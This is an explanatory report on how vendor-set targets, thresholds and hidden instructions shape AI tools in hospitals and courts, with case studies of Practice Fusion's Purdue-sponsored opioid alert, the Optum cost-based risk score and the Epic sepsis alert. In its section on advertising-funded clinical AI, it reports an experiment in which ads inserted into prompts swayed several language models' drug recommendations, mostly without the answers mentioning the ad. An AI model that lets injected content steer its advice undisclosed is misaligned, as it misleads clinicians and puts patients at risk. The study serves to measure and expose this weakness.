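# Professional judgement and accountability when vendors set the goals and settings of AI tools

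## How a vendor's choices reach a professional's decision

Doctors, nurses, judges, social workers and benefits officials now do part of their work with software that scores or sorts their cases or drafts documents about them. A hospital model gives every inpatient a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A court tool rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An insurer's program approves some requests for treatment and sends the rest to a doctor. A professional reviews the output and usually answers for the decision, but an outside company has already chosen what the software predicts, which records it was trained on and, often, how high a score must be to trigger an alert.

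That company is the vendor, and the hospital, insurer, court or agency that uses the tool is the deployer. Deployers usually buy their tools. The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 80% used models from the company that supplies their electronic health records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who studied how US cities buy AI, note that most government tools also come from outside vendors.

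### What the vendor decides

The table lists the choices in roughly the order a vendor makes them and shows who usually controls each one. Contracts vary, and a large hospital chain can negotiate more than a county court can.

| Choice | Who normally controls it | What the reviewing professional sees | What the reviewing professional can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training target | Vendor | Sometimes a line in a manual | Nothing |
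| Training data | Vendor | A summary at best | Nothing |
| Weights | Vendor, through training | Rarely anything | Nothing |
| Threshold | Vendor sets it; deployer can often adjust it | The alerts that result | Usually nothing |
| Display and defaults | Vendor, with some options for the deployer | The screen, without the alternatives | Minor personal settings |
| Later updates | Vendor | Release notes, if the deployer passes them on | Nothing |
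| Standing instructions to a language model | Vendor, sometimes the deployer | Rarely anything | Can add a request, cannot remove the instructions |
| Which language model runs underneath | Vendor | Sometimes a version name | Usually nothing |

**Training target.** A predictive model learns from past cases to estimate one recorded outcome, its training target. Often the outcome that matters was never recorded, so the vendor picks a measurable substitute. For example, there is no complete record of who commits crimes after release, only of who is arrested, so tools that claim to estimate reoffending predict re-arrest. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019), a law review article on how US agencies acquire machine learning, points out that arrest records also reflect where police patrol, and that police have historically patrolled communities of color more heavily. A "high risk"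 rating is therefore a forecast of police behavior as well as the defendant's. A judge may know this and still be unable to work out how much to adjust for it.

**Training data.** A model may be inaccurate for people unlike those in its training data. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for courts and prisons, used formulas derived from a sample of probationers in New York. In a 2007 evaluation for California's prison department, which Mulligan and Bamberger discuss, Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden could not tell whether the formulas would hold for Californian inmates and parolees. The remedy is local validation, which means testing the tool on the deployer's own cases before and during use. This takes data, statisticians and time, which a state prison department may have but a single judge or nurse does not.

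**Weights** can mean two things. In a points-based score, they are how much each factor counts. In a neural network, they are the learned numbers that turn inputs into an output, and nobody can work out a policy by reading them. Factors that work for the average case can give badly wrong results in other cases. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served East African Muslim communities from taking food stamps, after its fraud-detection system flagged large purchases made minutes apart and even-dollar totals. As Mulligan and Bamberger retell the case, the shoppers often lacked transport and so bought a lot in one trip, ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound, and sometimes took home a whole goat to freeze.

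Few agencies could have checked the weights of the tools they used. In 2018 Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman published the results of open-records requests about six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm, including its factors and weights, and a substantial account of how it was developed.

A tool's threshold is the score at which it raises an alert, approves a request or sends a case to a person. Vendors commonly ship the tool with a default threshold. Amazon's face-matching service Rekognition came with a default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon's documentation recommended 99% or higher for many police uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at the default threshold, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A police department could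 have changed the threshold, but an officer looking at a match on a screen may never have learned that it was adjustable.

Display covers the wording, order and grouping of what appears, such as the cut-offs that turn a number into "low" or "high" risk. The rules for using the tool's output matter as much, and the deployer often has more control over them than the vendor. For example, a court system can require judges to justify on the record any departure from a risk score. Disagreeing with the score then takes more time than agreeing with it, and leaves the judge open to blame if the person goes on to commit a crime.

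A vendor can retrain a model or revise its inputs after the sale. A score of 60 may then mean something different from what it meant last month, so a threshold that the deployer chose for the old version becomes a different policy even though no one changed it. What a nurse has learned about when to trust the alerts also goes out of date.

These settings, together with the standing instructions described next, make up the tool's configuration: everything that someone fixes before the professional sees an output.

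### Language models

In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals already used generative AI inside their records system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. A language model that drafts clinical notes or summarises charts has a training target and weights like any other model, but it also receives standing instructions, written by the vendor, with every request. If the instructions for a note-drafting tool call for a short, confident summary, its drafts may repeatedly omit a doctor's spoken doubt about the diagnosis, and the doctor, who never sees the instructions, has no reason to suspect a pattern. There may also be no visible threshold for the doctor to question, because the model's training and the vendor's wording, which can be edited overnight, determine when it hedges, refuses or flags a gap.

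The vendor can also replace the underlying model, which another company may have built. SweetREX, a tool used in the US federal government, runs mainly on Google's Gemini. According to a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the government is therefore unlikely to fully understand how the model was trained, even though agencies are legally expected to explain the reasoning behind their rules. In a hospital, the chain can run from model developer to records vendor to hospital to doctor, and each knows less than the one before about what shaped the generated text.

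Sometimes an AI tool comes into use without anyone at the deployer deciding to adopt it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes general-purpose tools, not certified as medical devices, that come to guide care as working habits gradually drift. The settings the vendor chose for general use then apply to clinical work by default.

### One threshold, 1,000 patients

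Setting the threshold is a value judgement, although it looks like the most technical item on the list. In an example with invented numbers, a hospital runs a risk tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the illness. Each patient gets a score from 0 to 100, and the tool alerts a nurse when the score reaches the threshold. The tool is decent but imperfect, so some ill patients score low and some healthy ones score high.

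| Threshold | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms | All alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 44 | 57% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| 30 | 45 | 5 | 285 | 330 | 14% |

The model is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 finds 15 more ill patients but adds 76 false alarms, about five for each extra patient found. Lowering it again, to 30, finds only five more patients and adds 190 false alarms, or 38 for each.

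Which row is best? Count a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed illness as *r* units. Total harm is then *r* times the number of missed patients, plus the number of false alarms:

- at 70: 25*r* + 19
- at 50: 10*r* + 95
- at 30: 5*r* + 285

The threshold of 70 does the least harm if *r* is below about 5, the threshold of 50 if *r* is between about 5 and 38, and the threshold of 30 if *r* is higher. The patients' records can help to estimate the consequences of a missed illness or an unnecessary test, but not how much weight each should have against the other. Staffing also matters, because at ten minutes per alert the threshold of 30 creates 55 hours of work and the threshold of 70 creates a little over seven.

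If a vendor justifies its threshold as the most accurate one, meaning the one that classifies the largest share of all patients correctly, it has set *r* at 1 and treated a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm. Few clinicians would accept that for sepsis. Accuracy is 95.6% at the threshold of 70, 89.5% at 50 and 71% at 30, while a tool that never raised an alert would score 95%.

Mulligan and Bamberger make the same point about Rekognition's default, writing that such choices "do not have answers in data". Engineers still make these choices, sometimes well. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias describes a lung-cancer detector whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false positives. He thinks they chose correctly, though he grants that a wrong cancer diagnosis can do great financial, practical and emotional damage. Many patients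 would probably agree with the choice, but the designers made it for them.

An override, meaning a professional's decision to depart from the tool's output, corrects only errors that the professional has some reason to notice. At the threshold of 70, a clinician can review the 19 false alarms and dismiss them, but receives no alert for the 25 missed patients.

### Reviewing the output

People who review a machine's output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, when other evidence points the other way. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on computer aids of the kind pilots use, calls these commission errors and omission errors. In one of the report's simulations, students with an automated monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.18. Yet the students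 with the monitor did better on the task as a whole. A tool can therefore improve average performance while making its users worse at catching its failures.

The threshold directly affects omission errors. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision tools, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low score as active reassurance. *Deciding with the machine*, a paper on nursing, describes two scenarios on an ordinary ward. One nurse has dismissed so many false sepsis alerts that dismissing them has become a reflex. A less experienced colleague delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. Whoever sets the threshold influences how often each of these happens. Fluent text from language models may make automation bias worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no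 direct test of this among the studies it covered.

Telling reviewers to be more careful goes only so far, because rejecting an output takes more than alertness. It takes professional standing, which has three parts:

- **Knowledge:** the professional understands enough about the case and the tool to see that the output is wrong.
- **Authority:** the rules of the job allow the professional to depart from it.
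- **Recognition:** other people, managers above all, treat the departure as a competent judgement and act on it.

Any of the three can be missing when the others are present. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool that rates the risk of severe partner violence. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, graded students by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Between 2014 and 2019, job-centre advisers in Poland could formally override a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade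 overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Because the advisers' authority was not recognised, it made little difference in practice.

Reviewers need more than standing. The EDPS says they must also be trying to prevent harm. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, could in theory override the system, but their managers set volume targets.

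### Who answers, and for what

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Discussions of AI tools tend to treat several duties as one. Suppose that one of the 25 patients whom the invented tool missed at the threshold of 70 then dies.

Professional accountability concerns the clinician's conduct. A licensing body or a panel of peers asks whether a competent nurse or doctor would have relied on the tool when it gave no alert. Legal liability concerns compensation or a penalty, and a court may have to divide it among the clinician, hospital and vendor under rules that differ by country. Institutional governance concerns how the hospital selects, tests and monitors tools, including who approved a threshold of 70, on what evidence, and whether anyone has reviewed it since. A disciplinary hearing could clear the clinician without any change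 to the threshold.

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, draws these distinctions for clinical AI and adds regulatory oversight. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the hospital literature, also separates the vendor's duties on accuracy, updates and transparency, and finds all of these responsibilities under-specified in the studies it covers. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that more than one body was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, which could mean thorough checking but could equally mean that each body assumes another has done it.

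An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no one who controlled its cause has to answer for it. The obvious remedy is to hold people accountable for what they control. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* proposes roughly this: clinicians should not answer for the design or failures of models they did not develop, deploy, control or audit. The principle is attractive for training targets and weights, where it is clear who has control. It is harder to apply to thresholds, because the vendor supplies the number, the hospital can change it, and the nurse can examine the patient anyway. Each has some control, so each has a reason to blame the others.

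### Where discretion and blame go

Scholars of public administration described this transfer of control before machine learning was common in hospitals or courts. Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that officials who deal directly with the public make policy in practice, since they decide how general rules apply in individual cases. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how student-grant officers in the Netherlands lost that discretion. Officers once telephoned students to ask how they were doing and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. Later the agency removed officials from routine cases. The discretion had passed to system designers, who had to decide what the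 law's vague terms meant before they could write the program.

Decisions could also be unfair before automation. Officers sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and automation ended that kind of unfairness. Bovens and Zouridis also limited their claim to large agencies that apply legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether nursing, teaching or policing would change in the same way. Unlike a form processor, a nurse with a sepsis score still sees the person the decision affects.

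Mulligan and Bamberger consider tools whose designers work outside the agency that uses them. When an agency writes a rule, US administrative law generally requires it to give reasons, keep a record and let the public comment. When it buys software, procurement law focuses on price, competition and fair bidding, and generally lets only losing bidders object. An agency can therefore adopt a policy on false alarms or on the use of gender in a risk score without deliberating about it or even knowing it has done so. Private hospitals don't have to invite public comment, but a purchasing committee can make the same mistake and adopt a clinical policy while believing it is choosing a product.

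Who is to blame when such a policy does harm? Matthias (2004) assumes that people can justly be held responsible only for what they could control. A manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that states how the machine will behave. If the machine keeps learning in use, this transfer fails, because the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do and the operator never could. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

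The argument is strongest for behaviour that nobody foresaw, such as some language-model output. It applies poorly to the vendor's other choices. People chose re-arrest as a target and shipped a threshold of 80%. Even in the lung-cancer example, the programmer knew in which direction the program would err. In such cases nobody has a duty to answer for the choice, but a law or a contract can create that duty.

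Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, starts from the opposite observation, that somebody usually does get blamed. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person who had limited control over a system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the technology's reputation. Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But other people had designed the control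 room, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that clogged on the morning of the accident.

Much of this evidence comes from press coverage of industrial accidents, and a hospital or a court may apportion blame differently. Some clinicians already believe they are responsible for AI errors in the notes they sign. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of clinicians' online discussions, quotes one on invented details in AI-written notes: "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility". Another commenter says that any system that rewards productivity discourages proofreading. Online comments cannot establish what a court would decide.

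## An opioid alert designed with a drug maker: Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company founded in 2005, gave independent doctors free software for keeping patient records. It made money from advertising and from drug companies, which paid it to build clinical alerts into the software. In March 2016 it signed a contract worth nearly $1 million with Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, to build an alert about pain. Tens of thousands of doctors' offices used the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The alert stayed in the software from July 2016 until spring 2019.

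Much of what is known comes from the companies' own emails. Practice Fusion admitted the main facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which refers to Purdue as "Pharma Co. X"; the department named Purdue later. The formal charges, in the department's *Information* (2020), go beyond what the company admitted.

### From sales plan to alert

Practice Fusion proposed the deal to Purdue. When the companies first talked, in autumn 2013, one idea was for the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. Federal prosecutor Christina Nolan said that Purdue, whose sales were falling, had no interest in an alert about opioid risks, VTDigger reported.

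By March 2015, Practice Fusion was offering Purdue an alert. Doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses. A salesperson told colleagues that Purdue was therefore considering pain assessments at every visit. The slides that Practice Fusion staff took to Purdue's headquarters described an alert "based on" the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. These drugs act over many hours, are more dangerous than immediate-release opioids, and made Purdue more money. The target patients in the slides were people who had never taken an opioid and people taking immediate-release opioids.

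Practice Fusion calculated that Purdue would get back 5.8 to 7.8 times what it paid. A revised estimate was that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. The manager responsible told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Purdue itself expected a lower return, at first $2 for each dollar spent and later $1.31.

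In the contract, the companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. Practice Fusion admitted that they had also added a research study partly to make the deal look like a medical project. After the first design call, Practice Fusion staff wrote that success would mean "APPROPRIATELY" increasing prescriptions for Purdue's drugs.

### What the doctor saw

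The finished tool had three prompts. The first asked the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a questionnaire about the pain and its effects if a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third asked for a treatment plan if a patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

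The doctor filled in the plan using a drop-down menu of ten options in alphabetical order. The options included non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy, referral to a specialist, surgery and, in seventh place, "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". Purdue's marketers had asked for the mention of extended-release drugs. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved it.

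A doctor could reasonably have taken this for a balanced list. A reader can see its faults only by comparing it with the guidance of the time, including a March 2016 guideline from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Staff at both companies read that guideline while designing the alert.

| Guidance at the time | What the alert did |
|---|---|
| CDC: prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain | Listed opioids on an equal footing with everything else |
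| CDC: start with immediate-release opioids and keep extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain | Offered extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Label of Purdue's main product: only for pain that needs round-the-clock treatment and has no adequate alternative | Offered the drugs after two scores of 4, even if these came from separate short-term complaints |
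| Medical journal article behind most of the menu: screen patients for substance-use disorders and monitor them | Included no screening or monitoring |
| Federal quality measure cited in the contract: make a plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Asked for a plan only for chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more |

The score of 4 was a threshold, like the one in the sepsis example, and whoever set it decided which patients' pain called for a treatment plan. According to a Purdue email from April 2016 that prosecutors quoted, the company's director of e-marketing, who was not a doctor, needed to "sign off" on the alert's clinical logic.

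### The effect on prescribing

In its first five months the alert fired during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. By spring 2019 it had fired about 230 million times.

In December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that doctors were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that pain had eased in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share for any type of drug it compared. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, which had not had a proper legal review, but the alerts kept running for more than two years.

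Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The U.S. Department of Justice inferred from this difference that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. The comparison is weak evidence that the alerts caused the difference, because they fired for patients in pain, and doctors who see many such patients would prescribe more opioids anyway.

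Li and Zhou (2025) made a better comparison in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They followed about 57,000 doctors from 2013 to 2021 through the records of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Of these doctors, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed. The rest worked in the same areas and specialties but used other software. While the alert was live, Practice Fusion's users made 5.9% more claims a year for long-acting opioids than expected from the other doctors' trend, or about 0.8 extra claims per doctor. Purdue's products are long-acting opioids. Claims for short-acting opioids did not differ significantly.

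Opioid prescribing was declining everywhere, so "more" here means that prescribing by Practice Fusion's users fell less than other doctors' did. The users averaged 16.2 long-acting opioid claims per year before the alert, 13.7 during it and 9.5 afterwards. The other doctors' average fell from 17.5 to 8.7 over the same period.

The gap also doubled after the alert was removed, to 11.6% in 2019–2021. It persisted among doctors who had new patients because they had moved or changed employer, so it is hard to attribute to existing patients asking for repeat prescriptions. Li and Zhou attribute it to a habit formed by the alert. That is plausible, but the growth after the alert's removal could also reflect some other difference between doctors who chose free software and those who did not. But the two groups had followed similar trends before the alert, and the gap did not appear for drugs that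 Practice Fusion had not promoted, which makes such a difference a less likely explanation.

### Who was penalised

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), this included a criminal fine of $25.4 million and the $959,700 it had received from Purdue. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, some unrelated to opioids. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, these claims covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and allegations that the company had obtained federal certification for its software by deceit. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid scheme.

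Prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after three years if Practice Fusion kept to the terms of the agreement. The company had to publish the underlying documents and have an independent body approve any future sponsored alert. It had not come forward voluntarily. Even after prosecutors demanded documents about Purdue, it repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling.

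Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to several offences, including the payment to Practice Fusion. In April 2026 a court ordered it to pay a $3.544 billion fine and forfeit another $2 billion, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* records. Purdue was bankrupt, and the government may collect only $225 million of this, according to KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026). Prosecutors charged none of the company's employees or owners, according to OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026).

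The first individual prosecutors charged was Steven Mack, Practice Fusion's former director of national accounts. His offence was deleting hundreds of files relevant to the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. Mack received a year's probation, a $20,000 fine and community service, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024).

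The Justice Department announced no penalty for doctors who had followed the alert. It treated them as misled by the vendor, and an official said the department expected "honesty and candor to the physicians making treatment decisions". The agreement protected only Practice Fusion from prosecution, though, and did not stop a patient or a licensing board from challenging a particular prescription. Still, unlike in Elish's moral crumple zones, the companies that had chosen the settings took most of the blame, but only after a criminal investigation that was partly covert.

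### Why doctors' freedom to ignore the alert was not enough

Any doctor could ignore the alert, and it usually changed nothing. Even if it caused close to 100,000 extra prescriptions, the upper limit of "tens of thousands", that would be fewer than one for every 2,000 alerts. But the alert fired so often that a very small change in behaviour added up to many prescriptions. No doctor would have noticed writing one more prescription a year, but Practice Fusion could see the pattern because it had all the doctors' records.

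These doctors had the professional authority to reject the suggestion, and nobody would have questioned them for doing so. But they did not know that a drug company's marketing department had paid for the prompt and helped to write it. Many doctors would be sceptical if a sales representative suggested asking every patient about pain, but these doctors had little reason to doubt a questionnaire inside the patient's own record. Practice Fusion's manager called the project a "non branded effort", and doctors received the alerts, in the U.S. Department of Justice's words, as "objective medical guidance".

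The alert also contained no false statement for a careful doctor to catch. Recording pain is routine, and every treatment it listed suits some patients. A doctor who looked for research on the alert might have been reassured. At a public symposium, the two companies presented a poster reporting that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the companies did not analyse actual opioid prescriptions and did not mention the marketing money or the aim of selling more extended-release opioids.

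Even without knowing about the sponsor, a doctor who followed the public CDC guideline and the warnings on the drug's label would not have started a new patient on OxyContin for moderate pain. It is therefore fair to criticise individual prescriptions, but the guidance was weak protection for patients because it depended on busy doctors remembering what the vendor had left out. Knowing about the scheme does seem to have helped. Li and Zhou found a smaller lasting effect on prescribing in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention, while state limits on opioid prescriptions made little difference.

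### AI answer services funded by drug advertising

Several newer services also give doctors free clinical software and charge companies that want to reach them. The best known is OpenEvidence, which uses a language model to answer medical questions from published research. It is open about its advertising income, as Practice Fusion was, but Practice Fusion concealed that a drug company had paid for a clinical alert and helped design it. Nobody has shown that advertisers influence OpenEvidence's answers.

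OpenEvidence (2024) says that the systems that produce its answers are fully unconnected to those that display adverts, which it calls an "impenetrable separation", and that it clearly marks the adverts. Its policy permits contextual adverts, which relate to what the user is reading, and native adverts, which resemble the content around them. OpenEvidence can change the policy at any time at its sole discretion.

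An advert could influence a doctor even if the answer beside it is sound. Medical journal editors have a rule against selling adverts to appear next to articles about the same product, but some AI tools for doctors place adverts this way, according to *Are physicians easy prey?* by EBSCO, which sells a competing service. Nina Singh and Michelle Mello, in a Viewpoint summarised by Populer, call for strict limits on targeting adverts at particular questions, clear labels, and continuing oversight by health systems and professional bodies. They also acknowledge that advertising pays for access for clinicians whose institutions have no subscriptions.

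Adverts could also change a model's answer if they are included in its input. Researchers from Harvard and Mount Sinai tested this on twelve general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not on OpenEvidence. They gave each model 33 clinical cases and asked it to choose among four drugs. Shryock (2026) reported in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that placing a clearly labelled advert before the case raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

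*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French-language account of the experiment, gives the results by company. The adverts had an effect of more than 20 percentage points on all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 on OpenAI's, but no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. They moved the choice from one acceptable drug to another and did not lead the models to recommend unsuitable treatments. Only 30% of the answers mentioned the advert. A doctor checking such an answer against a guideline would find nothing wrong with it, much as with Practice Fusion's menu. The experiment used models from February 2026 and put the advert directly into the question, which OpenEvidence says its design rules out. The results show why adverts should be kept separate from the question, but they are not evidence that OpenEvidence has failed to do this.

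Independent tests of OpenEvidence have examined other questions. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, found no confirmed fabrications among 4,979 citations, but did not check whether the cited papers supported the answers. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that its mistakes in advising how urgently patients need care tended towards caution.

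Two larger comparisons in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence's overall quality. A *Nature Medicine* study from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence on exam questions and on 100 real questions from doctors. In a later preprint, 149 doctors graded answers to 620 questions that users had put to OpenEvidence, and OpenEvidence came out ahead. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a vendor's blog post, attributes the disagreement largely to the different questions, judges and model versions. OpenEvidence disputed the first study, whose authors stand by it. JMIR reported that OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the second study's data collection and paid the doctors who graded the answers.

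None of these studies tested whether advertising affects the answers, which would be hard for an outsider to do. Even drug companies' marketers cannot always confirm that OpenEvidence can retrieve a particular article, according to *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug*, which the marketing agency Precision AQ wrote for them. A researcher can ask OpenEvidence the same question many times and count how often it names a given drug. To link a change in that count to advertising, the researcher would also need to know when each campaign ran, which papers the service could retrieve at the time, and whether the company had changed the model between counts. OpenEvidence holds those records, as Practice Fusion held the prescribing data.

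## Hospital scores trained on stand-ins: the Optum risk score and the Epic sepsis alert

A clinical tool can steer care towards the wrong goal, even without a sponsor like Purdue, if the vendor trains it on a stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as re-arrest in place of reoffending.

During training, a program compares the model's prediction for each past patient with the recorded outcome, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If the recorded outcome is the patient's medical bill, a factor gains weight when it helps to predict bills, whether or not it relates to illness. The vendor may call the result a health risk score, but it ranks patients by expected spending. For most patients, this roughly matches a ranking by illness, because sick people tend to cost more. The rankings differ for people who are ill but cost little. A low score for such a person correctly predicts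 their spending, which is what the vendor set the model to predict.

The problem is hard to detect because vendors usually test a model against the same kind of outcome they trained it on. A model can pass that test and still miss the patients the hospital bought it to find.

### Cost in place of illness

Many US insurers and hospital groups run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing support and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so they use a score to decide whom to consider. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They did not name the vendor, but press reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The model behind the score used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following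 year.

Cost was an understandable choice. Insurers record it for every patient, and no single measure of illness is as complete. A programme that is supposed to save money also has a reason to look for patients whose care is expensive.

Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had both the scores and the same patients' diagnoses, test results and bills. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients' blood pressure, diabetes and other conditions were also less well controlled.

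Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Black patients cost roughly $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because unequal access to care reduced spending on them. The model reproduced this difference even though race was not an input, because the difference was in the costs it was trained to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect on who got help in two ways. They first simulated a correction, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but a vendor could not simply ship the simulated correction as a product.

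The researchers then tested a change that a vendor could make, keeping the data but changing the target. They trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores with the cost model and 26.7% with the chronic-conditions model. The researchers also contacted the vendor, which found the same bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. Together, they tested a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

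### What the doctors' review corrected

The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it gave the patient's primary care doctor the score and some background information, and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

If doctors had noticed that some Black patients were sicker than their scores implied, they could have enrolled more of them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, far less than a different target would have.

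These figures reflect more than medical judgement, because patients can decline a place and administrators also influence enrolment. Review achieved so little partly because one patient's chart can't show that Black patients with a score of, say, 80 tend to be sicker than white patients with the same score. As with Practice Fusion's alert, the pattern appears only across many patients. Also, sick patients who scored below the 55th percentile never reached a doctor's list.

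Optum told *The Washington Post* in 2019 that such tools should never substitute for a doctor's expertise and knowledge of the patient. This is sensible advice for customers, but the doctors' expertise was already part of the process at this hospital, and most of the bias remained.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems is the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals, with 42% of the acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

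Sepsis is harder to define than cost. No single test settles whether a patient has it, and experts disagree about when it starts. Epic relied on billing codes, the diagnosis codes a hospital enters to get paid. A code shows that somebody eventually diagnosed sepsis and charged for treating it, but it gives little indication of when the patient began to deteriorate, which is what a nurse with an early-warning alert needs to know.

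Epic suggested hospitals set the alert to fire at a score between 5 and 8. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, an operations committee chose 6. The hospital therefore shared in the decision, but chose from within the range Epic had suggested.

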